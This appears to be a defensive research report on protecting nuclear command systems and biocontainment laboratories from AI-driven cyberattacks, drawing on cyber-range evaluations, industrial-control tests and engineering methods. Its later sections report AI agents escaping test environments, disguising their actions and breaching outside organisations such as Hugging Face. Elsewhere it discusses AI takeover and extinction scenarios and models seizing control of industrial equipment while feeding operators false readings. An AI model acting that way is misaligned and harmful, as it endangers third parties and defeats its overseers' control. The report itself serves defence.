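# Hardening nuclear command, high-containment laboratories and similar systems against attack by highly capable AI

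## Which systems are at stake and who might attack them

A high-consequence system is one whose misuse or failure could kill very many people. The two main examples are the systems that control nuclear weapons and the laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Both depend on computers, which have flaws that an intruder can use. Security specialists have worried about such intrusions for years, mostly by foreign intelligence services. The newer worry is that capable AI will give many more people the skill to break in, or that an AI system will break in without being asked to. Hardening such a system means making it difficult to misuse or disable, even for a very good attacker who already has access to part of it.

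### From sensor to weapon, and from freezer to door

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, people, procedures and links that a state uses to warn of attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold launch orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes it as a "system of systems" with two duties, to ensure authorised use and to prevent unauthorised or accidental launch. These duties conflict because a check that stops a forged order can also delay a real one.

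In the United States, the nuclear command chain starts with infrared satellites and ground-based radars that watch for missile launches, and other space-based sensors that locate nuclear explosions. Fixed and mobile command posts interpret the data. The president decides, perhaps after consulting others. Wired and wireless links then carry the order to the crews, who authenticate it before acting, and many weapons have their own locks. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, divides the work into five functions: planning, managing the forces, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, complains in *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems* that discussion of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) tends to focus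 only on the moment of launch.

Plenty of exposed equipment lies outside the chain. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, lists thirteen areas that might be open to attack, including weather data, transport, assembly facilities and the positioning data that submarines use. Lin adds the simulations that American scientists now use instead of test explosions to judge whether old warheads still work.

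High-containment laboratories operate at biosafety level 3 or 4, the top two of four levels, and are built to keep dangerous pathogens inside. Fans keep the air pressure in the inner rooms lower than outside, so that any leak runs inward, and filters clean the outgoing air. Interlocks, devices that block an action until set physical conditions hold, stop two doors of an airlock from opening together. Freezers store the pathogen stocks, and records show what each freezer contains, who removed a vial and which staff may enter. Computers control or monitor much of this. If a fan stops, an alarm sounds and people stop work, and the failure alone is unlikely to start an epidemic. Altering the inventory could be far more dangerous, because it sets off no alarm and could hide the loss of a vial of a virus that spreads between people.

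### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, equipment or procedure that lets somebody do what the designers meant to prevent. An exploit is the program or technique that takes advantage of it. The attacker also needs a path to the flaw. Unal and Lewis call this path an attack vector, and their examples include remote malware, code planted earlier, and people. They define the attack surface as the number of vulnerabilities in a system or network. Engineers often use the term more loosely to mean all the points where an outsider could try to get in.

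Intruders usually get in through an ordinary machine, such as an office computer, then use stolen passwords and existing permissions to move from machine to machine. The security of a critical network therefore depends heavily on whether it is really separate from the office network. In December 2020 it emerged that attackers had inserted malicious code into software from the company SolarWinds. The US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the country's warheads, reported that the malware had reached only its business networks. This did not much reassure Lin, who writes that many security specialists have found such networks to be less separate than their owners claim, and that careless people carry things from one to the other. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, a guest on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how things spread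 through a network, and argues that the structure of nuclear networks determines how vulnerable they are.

What an intruder can do depends on the kind of computer they reach. Office IT handles information such as email, payroll and documents. A breach there can be ruinous, but staff can usually disconnect a machine, repair it and restore the files. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers that sense and control physical equipment, such as valves, fans, doors and motors, so a wrong command can set that equipment moving. OT also tends to stay in service for decades, and its operators are reluctant to switch it off for an update because the process it controls has to keep running. In 2003 a worm called Slammer, which spread by flooding networks with traffic, got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, although nobody had aimed it at a power station. It shut down a display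 of the reactor's safety readings for five hours.

Weapons systems are not obviously better protected than office computer systems. Lin cites a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on tests of American weapons systems then in development. The testers used fairly simple tools to take control of systems and went largely unnoticed. They did not test every system or try everything a sophisticated adversary might.

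### Four kinds of harm

An intruder can trigger an unauthorised action, block a necessary one, give people false information, or help someone steal. A defence against one of these often doesn't protect against the others.

| Harm | Nuclear example | Laboratory example | Defence that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | A crew receives a forged launch order | A remote command releases a containment door | Locks, interlocks and second people that a message alone cannot satisfy |
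| Blocked action | Leaders cannot reach their missile crews | Ventilation stops and will not restart | Spare equipment of a different design, and manual control |
| False information | Screens show missiles that do not exist | A gauge shows safe air pressure when the pressure is wrong | Independent sensors, and time to compare them |
| Theft | A weapon disappears while base security is down | A vial disappears and the record shows it in place | Guards, seals and physical counts |

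The best-known nuclear cases were accidents. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning systems show missiles heading for the United States. In 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight on clouds for five incoming missiles. In 2010 a badly installed circuit card caused launch crews to lose contact with 50 nuclear missiles in Wyoming for most of an hour. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), treats all three as signs of what an attacker could cause on purpose. The accidents do seem to show what an attack could lead to, but they are weaker evidence of how difficult it would be, because an attacker, unlike a faulty chip, must first get into the system.

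Their example for theft is Incirlik air base in Turkey, where the United States stored nuclear weapons. During the 2016 coup attempt, the base lost power and the authorities detained its Turkish commander on suspicion of taking part. In such chaos, they argue, an attacker could use cyber tools to defeat the access controls around the weapons. They consider a forged launch order sent through a compromised command system, probably the harm most people think of first, less credible than their other scenarios, but they allow that the risk may grow.

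An attacker can do some damage without breaking into a system. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer point out that a believable lie about having planted malware in a weapon could shake confidence as badly as the malware would. Finding real malware during a crisis might be worse still, because leaders would have to guess its purpose and how far it had spread.

The defences also conflict with each other, so designers have to decide which failure they would rather have. An extra lock on a weapon makes a forged order less useful, but it also gives a saboteur another part to jam. A laboratory door that stays shut when the power fails keeps the pathogen in, but it may also trap staff inside.

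### A state, a small group, or the AI itself

States have by far the best access of any potential attacker. They can recruit insiders, tamper with parts before delivery, plant dormant code, and pay a team to work on one target for years. In early 2018, American officials reported that Russian hackers had established a foothold in critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. In *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, Krishnan (2026) describes tracing Chinese state-sponsored campaigns against American infrastructure during a six-month study of AI-enabled attacks. AI mainly lets states do more of this work and do it faster. Reiner says that attackers already use it to pick targets, process stolen data and find vulnerabilities more quickly.

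A state that breaks into an opponent's NC3 is probably not trying to cause a launch. Unal and Lewis think the biggest threat comes from states that try to neutralise an opponent's weapons. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer expect a faked missile warning to come from a third party or a non-state group. They think a state would more likely blind the warning system to hide a real strike.

Fear of retaliation restrains states as well. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argue that this restraint should survive even large advantages in AI, as long as the victim can still strike back. Attacking the victim's digital networks may be the most plausible way to prevent that. Rodriguez, the interviewer, notes in her summary that bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-targeted strikes but that the networks between leaders and weapons are not.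 However, nobody can rehearse a malware campaign on the real target. An attacker who needs near-certainty will find that hard to accept, because one surviving submarine could destroy its cities.

A small group using AI has far fewer resources than a state. AI can supply skill, but not a security pass, a cooperative manufacturer or ten years of cover. Unal, in *Cyber Armageddon* (2018), judged that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would take "extraordinary state-level capabilities", including physical or virtual access to closed networks. Laboratories look like the more realistic target, because many belong to universities and health agencies, which have outside contractors, visiting scientists and ordinary office networks. Criminals have reason to avoid years-long operations, which cost money, delay payment and risk discovery. Terrorists may accept a long wait. People linked to the Islamic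 State watched the movements of a Belgian nuclear scientist, though their reasons were still unclear when Unal and Lewis wrote. The threat of retaliation is also weak against people who have no territory to lose and may expect to die.

The last attacker is an AI agent acting outside its instructions. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps using software tools, with little or no human help. It begins with whatever access its operators gave it, which may be nothing of interest or may include a company's whole network. For physical steps, it needs connected equipment, robots, or people whom it pays or deceives. It does not get bored, and copies of it can work in parallel, but its operators can switch it off, so a long campaign depends on staying hidden. Because the agent has no cities to strike, it is not obvious what retaliation against it would mean.

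An agent could also cause a catastrophe without intending to. It could disturb a laboratory's ventilation while pursuing a narrow task that led through the building's network. Causing a catastrophe deliberately would require much more capability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the judgement in that year's International AI Safety Report that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The article also mentions recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

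The victim of an attack may not be able to tell quickly which of these attackers is responsible. A missile has a launch point, but an intrusion may look the same whether a government ordered it, a small group bought the tools for it, or an AI agent exceeded its orders. The victim could retaliate against an uninvolved country, and a third party might attack in order to provoke that retaliation.

### How the question changed

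The Chatham House paper of January 2018 begins by noting that states first built nuclear weapons systems when computers were new and gave little thought to malicious intrusion. It discusses AI in only a few paragraphs, mostly as something that armed forces might install. It also raises concerns about automation bias, the habit of believing a machine's output without questioning it.

The NTI report followed in September and was bleaker. Its study group of former officials, military leaders and technical experts concluded that technical security measures cannot on their own give enough confidence in nuclear weapons systems, and that governments should assume any system with digital parts may already be compromised. The group relied on a 2013 finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that no technical approach would comprehensively protect the department against a determined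 adversary. On this view, part of the remedy is policy, such as giving leaders more time to decide.

In 2021 Lin, who had been a member of the NTI group, largely agreed with the many senior officers who considered the cyber threat to the existing American NC3 system "fairly minimal". He attributed this to the system's old architecture of fixed, point-to-point links, which connected even the newer components and was largely cut off from the rest of the world. The modernisation programme would replace those links with the kind of networks used elsewhere, and so remove much of this protection, which the country had more or less by luck.

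In all three works the attacker is human. Reiner distinguishes two newer problems: AI as the attacker's tool, and AI as a component of NC3 with weaknesses of its own. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a later NTI study by Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), draws on interviews with 32 experts and warns more about the vulnerability of staff than of machines. Phones and commercial databases reveal a great deal about the staff of nuclear forces, and AI can sort them into groups and send each one a tailored deception through channels that no one else monitors. The study also raises the concern that requiring a person to approve the decision, known as keeping a "human in the loop", may not be enough if that person has false information.

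### RAND's extinction study and its critics

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with a long history in nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, without assessing how likely it was to try.

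The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, considers three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately put AI into the decision chain. An AI might deceive the people who decide, through propaganda or manipulated technical data. Or an AI might gain unauthorised control, most likely through cyber interfaces while safeguards were weak. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too widely scattered for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.

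The team judged pathogens a greater threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, but the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100 percent. The attacker would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The report itself says only that it "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route. In every scenario, the AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

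The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million. The comparison is shaky because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country, and an AI would need some equivalent. A related reply to RAND's later work, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, describes a scenario in which an AI kills one percent of humanity and frightens the rest into submission, though its author admits this model is overly simple.

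The argument about extinction matters little for hardening, because a high-consequence system must not cause even a war that leaves survivors. RAND's reassurance about nuclear risk rests on the numbers of warheads and people, not on a finding that launch systems are safe. The Observatory notes that the RAND report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

Other critics think that AI adds little to threats that states already pose. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never surrender the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that this is why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed so easily in 2024 that humans must keep it. Leaders probably would refuse, but their refusal rules out only the first of RAND's nuclear routes, because deception and intrusion do not require their consent. The Arms Control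 Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes a similar point about the Biden–Xi agreement, warning that AI elsewhere in the system may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on.

A stronger form of the sceptical case rests on access. Major states already employ skilled hackers, but the isolation of closed nuclear networks and fear of the consequences keep them out. More skill does not remove either obstacle. Reiner even thought that, phishing and deepfakes aside, AI was then helping defenders more than attackers, though he expected that to end fairly soon. The access argument is persuasive for states attacking NC3, at least while the old wiring lasts. It is weaker for a small group attacking a poorly defended laboratory, where lack of skill may be the main thing that has kept attackers out.

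## What AI attackers have achieved in tests and incidents

Most public evidence about AI as an attacker comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where testers can watch an attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published results from three of them. Before that, it relied on short puzzles that each tested one skill. No model could solve its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. But a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step might still fail to carry out the whole sequence.

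### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. The model starts with a foothold inside, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI included no defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for actions that would set off alarms on a defended network.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its early ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. The operator needed no extra skill for this, only more money. The best run reached 22 of the 32 steps, which is less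 impressive than it sounds. By the paper's estimate a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack, so most of the work lay in the ten that remained. (AISI later put the total at 20 hours.)

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, matching the best run in the earlier paper. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

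Cooling Tower is closer to the equipment that matters in a laboratory. It simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a form of operational technology (OT). The best models in the early paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. Mythos Preview also failed to complete the attack in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence that it could not attack industrial equipment.

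That caution proved justified within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos kept the same model name, so an organisation that reviews its defences only when an AI laboratory announces a new model could miss an improvement of this size.

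### How fast the skill has grown

AISI also tracks progress by a model's "cyber time horizon", the length of self-contained hacking task that the model completes 80 percent of the time. A task's length is how long human experts need to complete it, which is either timed or estimated. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Similar measurements of software engineering by METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

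The exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and AISI has few human timings for any of them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap makes the published horizons underestimates. However, AISI says that a horizon measured on tidy, separate tasks does not show how a model would perform against a network with people guarding it.

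### Zero Energy

AISI built its next published range, Zero Energy, to answer part of that objection. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The builders tried to follow good practice and, unlike in earlier ranges, planted no weak path for the models to find.

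*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network whose corporate, management and research parts each had their own system of accounts. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and software on the machines looked for malicious activity. The model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no passwords. It had to gain administrative control of the research part without any hints from AISI.

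In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

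How the models succeeded arguably matters more than how often. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. An attacker that does its own research on the target is harder to plan for than one that only replays known techniques, which defenders can in principle keep out by fixing known vulnerabilities.

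The test differed from an attack on a real organisation in several ways, so the result does not show that AI can now break into any system. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The range had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten equipment that accumulates in a real organisation.

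AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models pass off their traffic as internal and reach protected machines without first compromising the outward-facing ones. This gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so the result is better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. Specialists spent five months on this network and a national agency reviewed its design, yet it still contained an error that an attacker could use, so few hospitals or universities could expect to do better.

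Some of the differences from real networks may also matter less for high-consequence systems than for companies. AISI notes that companies today rarely keep everything on their own premises, but a closed military network does. The lack of old, forgotten equipment also probably made the range harder to attack than many laboratories.

Models have had less success in tests on real products. The security company Irregular uses a benchmark called FrontierCyber to test whether models can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, which never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium and 39 percent of the Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent respectively. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on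 Hard than on Medium suggests that difficulty for people does not quite match difficulty for the model.

OpenAI nevertheless rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", and AISI thinks its results support that rating for both models. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion.

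### The official response, and attacks on real organisations

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that progress in these models changes their risk calculations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the practical advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, by fromIT, says organisations should assume that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date, and adds that only the urgency of the NCSC's advice is new.

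The agency's view of real attacks had already changed during the autumn. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned then that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. His warning conflicts with Philip Reiner's earlier judgement that AI was mostly helping defenders, though Reiner had expected that advantage to be short-lived.

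By 24 November the NCSC was describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software originally written for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This is somewhat reassuring for organisations that do the basics well, but much less so for those that run twenty-year-old controllers because they cannot stop the process to replace them.

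Speed is the most visible difference in individual cases. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to an intrusion at an internet provider. The attacker reached subscriber records and set up hidden access to three servers within 13 minutes. States appear to be using the same methods. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is an American defence contractor, and its report urges Washington to speed up work on offensive and defensive AI, so its more sweeping statements about autonomous warfare warrant some caution.

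### Moving a robot arm

The company's own experiments on industrial equipment are more valuable because they involved real hardware. In tests published in October 2026, Booz Allen had leading AI models attack an isolated laboratory in Virginia that stood in for a factory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robot arm and operators' control screens. The designers arranged these in layered zones, as in a working factory. They told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no manuals, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems.

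The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The experiment's rules required the models to wait for human approval before anything physical happened, but a real attacker would have no reason to do so.

Several findings bear directly on laboratories and weapons. One model identified a safety-critical device from network traffic alone. Another found that a single gateway had open, trusted connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had identified, so an attacker who controlled the gateway could reach them all. Such a gateway could cause a common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several safeguards at once. The same model also recognised that it could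 send commands to the controllers while feeding false readings to the operators' screens, which combines two harms that defenders usually plan for separately. In a containment laboratory, the equivalent would be a fan that stops while the gauge still shows safe air pressure.

Firewalls, separate zones and protective software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. One controller also rejected a stop command at first, and on one run a setting on the equipment itself prevented the motor from being started remotely. Neither obstacle made the system secure, but the equipment setting worked without anyone having to detect the attack.

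The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal means of communication, as a competent engineer could have done, but one run did in a short time what had taken several specialists days. Default passwords made the test easy, but equipment that uses them is common. Attackers have recently disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states and shut a British gas-turbine plant for four days, with or without help from AI. In May, the industrial security firm Dragos reported an intrusion into Mexican government bodies in which commercial AI identified a water-management interface as a possible way into industrial controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls.

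NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of cheap technology for leaving old weaknesses in place.

### Failed attempts and alarms

Models still fail often at some of these tasks. Even the improved Mythos Preview failed 7 of its 10 attempts at Cooling Tower. How much this protects a target depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

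Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that defenders catch a failed attempt with probability *d*, and that catching one lets them shut the attacker out permanently. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)). With *p* at 0.3 and no detection, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If the defenders catch half of the failed attempts, the chance drops to 46 percent, and if they catch every one, it drops to 30 percent. Tests on the early ranges measured something like *p* with *d* held at zero, so they leave out a large part of what protects a well-run site, where one conspicuous mistake may end the campaign.

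This kind of protection depends on the attacker failing at least once before succeeding. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but even at that rate most attacks like the one on Zero Energy would work on the first try. Defenders would have to notice the intruder during the run. A watchful team has a reasonable chance of doing so if attacks take a median of 15 hours, but almost none if they take 16 minutes.

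### Agents that nobody told to attack

In all of these tests, a person chose the model's target. In July 2026, however, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and, without being given it as a target, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Booz Allen notes that the break-in involved previously unknown vulnerabilities and reached a third party's working network.

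Croxton (2026) reports in *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* that hundreds of the agents collaborated to escape, disguised their actions and in some cases sacrificed themselves.

The agents were already being tested on their hacking skill, so attacking systems was close to their assigned work, and it would be a stretch to call the break-in spontaneous aggression. But Hugging Face was a real victim and had no part in the test. This is worrying for operators of high-consequence systems, because a laboratory could likewise become the victim of an evaluation it knows nothing about, even if nobody wishes it harm. The break-in did not require OpenAI's best model at the time, the unreleased Astra, which the company says took no part.

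The same month, Anthropic confirmed that three Claude models had breached three outside organisations during security evaluations, after its staff inadvertently gave the models access to the internet (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). Each model took a different approach. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer. Martin writes that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

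### Which defensive assumptions still hold

No public test covers a real NC3 system or a real high-containment laboratory. The evidence comes from simulated companies, an imitation factory and break-ins at organisations with ordinary networks. It applies fairly well to laboratories, because their offices resemble the simulated companies and their fans, valves and doors run on the sort of controllers that Booz Allen tested. It applies much less well to NC3, where the attacker may face undocumented equipment and links isolated from all other systems.

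The assumption that expertise is scarce now looks weakest. Defenders of industrial equipment could once count on few people understanding both hacking and control engineering. Booz Allen's models managed without any industrial guidance, and the NCSC finds that attackers already use cheap open models for ordinary intrusions. A commentary published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, suggests that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, people may keep an advantage in niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and insider work. The commentary may well be right about insiders. But the Booz Allen results suggest that the human advantage in attacking physical equipment is already shrinking, although Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges are a reason to think that the very best specialists still have one.

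Obscure equipment gives less protection than it used to. The models in Virginia identified unfamiliar devices by watching how they behaved, and the ones on Zero Energy learned about hardened services by experiment. Anyone can buy a commercial ventilation controller and experiment on it, so obscurity is now a poor defence for a laboratory. It will probably remain useful for some time in the older parts of NC3, because an attacker who cannot buy a launch system built to a secret design must learn on the live target and risk discovery with every probe.

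Attempts used to be expensive, which protected targets that were not worth a month of a specialist's time. At the median price of $168 per attempt, a thousand attempts on a network like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, roughly what an American employer spends on one experienced security engineer in a year. An attacker with that budget can target both a famous laboratory and an obscure one. This changes only if a failed attempt has consequences, such as alerting the defenders or revealing a technique the attacker wanted to save.

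Other assumptions still hold, including that an AI model has no physical presence. The model moved the robot arm because the arm's controller accepted commands over a network. It could not have turned a key, carried a vial out of a freezer or changed a switch that works only by hand. It could get a person to do these things by paying or deceiving them, but that is a different kind of attack and can fail in other ways.

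The attacker also still needs a path in. AISI gave its models a foothold or a network connection, and Booz Allen started its models at the edge of a connected plant. Neither experiment is evidence that a model can cross a gap where no signal, device or person passes. But it is hard to know that such a gap exists. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its agents, and Anthropic's evaluators did not realise that their models could reach the internet.

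## Engineering so that a digital intrusion cannot cause the worst outcome

The owner of equipment like Booz Allen's robot arm can try to keep intruders off the network, or can arrange the equipment so that no command from anyone produces the worst outcome. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), part of the US Department of Energy, has built a method on the second idea. According to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025), its researchers spent years finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy infrastructure before they concluded that nobody could patch them all and that utilities also needed "a physical backstop".

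### Starting from the outcome

INL calls the method consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE). *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume that the intruder is inside, has every password, can touch the equipment, understands the process and can afford any engineers and tools the job requires. Because the analysis already assumes a near-perfect attacker, it does not go out of date when a better AI model appears.

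The team needs engineers as well as security staff. It first names the outcomes the organisation could not bear, then lists events that would lead to them, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters. It drops any event that an attacker could not cause through a computer and scores the rest. In INL's example for an electricity company, the team rates each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight from 1 to 3, and divides the sum by the maximum of 70. One real accident, which scored 38, or 54 percent, began when a power cut at a new plant knocked out the control system. Neither the auxiliary oil pump nor the emergency pump started, so the steam turbine ran without oil, costing $42 million in repairs and lost income.

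That scale would not suit a high-consequence system. Safety has a weight of only 2, and its top rating covers the loss of "one or multiple" lives. An event that killed a million people and did no other damage would score 10 out of 70, or 14 percent, far below the ruined turbine. INL expects each organisation to write its own criteria. A laboratory or a missile force would probably do better with a simple threshold that puts any mass-casualty event at the top of the list, whatever its total score.

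Next the team maps what the outcome depends on. It works backwards from the component that would have to misbehave, through controllers, networks, manuals, maintenance routines, contractors and suppliers, looking for what INL calls "unverified trust", meaning anything the site relies on without checking. The finished map is dangerous because it contains knowledge that outsiders lack. Freeman and colleagues insist on strict rules about who may see it, but they consider it more dangerous not to draw the map. Those rules are more important because, as Reiner observes, attackers already use AI to process stolen data.

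The team then plans the attack as an intruder would. There may be hundreds of routes to the outcome, but they tend to converge at choke points, where protection is most effective. Oberhaus describes a gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut the fuel supply to power stations. INL's team narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline down to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

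The team chooses defences only in the last phase. INL reserves the word "protection" for a change that makes the outcome impossible to cause by digital means. Suppose a controller runs the pump that fills a storage tank, and an overflow would be catastrophic. The engineers can fit a separate float switch that cuts the pump's power when the liquid gets too high. An intruder who has taken over the controller can still order the pump to run, but the pump has no electricity. INL calls anything weaker, such as an alarm, a response plan or a faster repair, a "mitigation".

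The public evidence that CCE works is thin. INL reports more than 35 engagements with utilities and defence installations, and a successful first trial at Florida Power and Light, but this is its own account and includes no comparison with similar sites that did not use the method. The argument for CCE rests mostly on the reasoning behind the float switch, that a physical device can stop a pump whatever the software commands. That reasoning is hard to fault when the outcome is a physical event. But a false missile warning or an altered pathogen inventory does harm by misleading people, so there is no equipment to disconnect, and the team will often have to settle for mitigations.

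### Interlocks, valves, keys and safety controllers

Idaho National Laboratory also promotes cyber-informed engineering, a broader set of principles for designers. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* describes the aim as "deterministic mitigations". These engineering changes, many of which are older than computers, limit or eliminate a consequence instead of only making it less likely.

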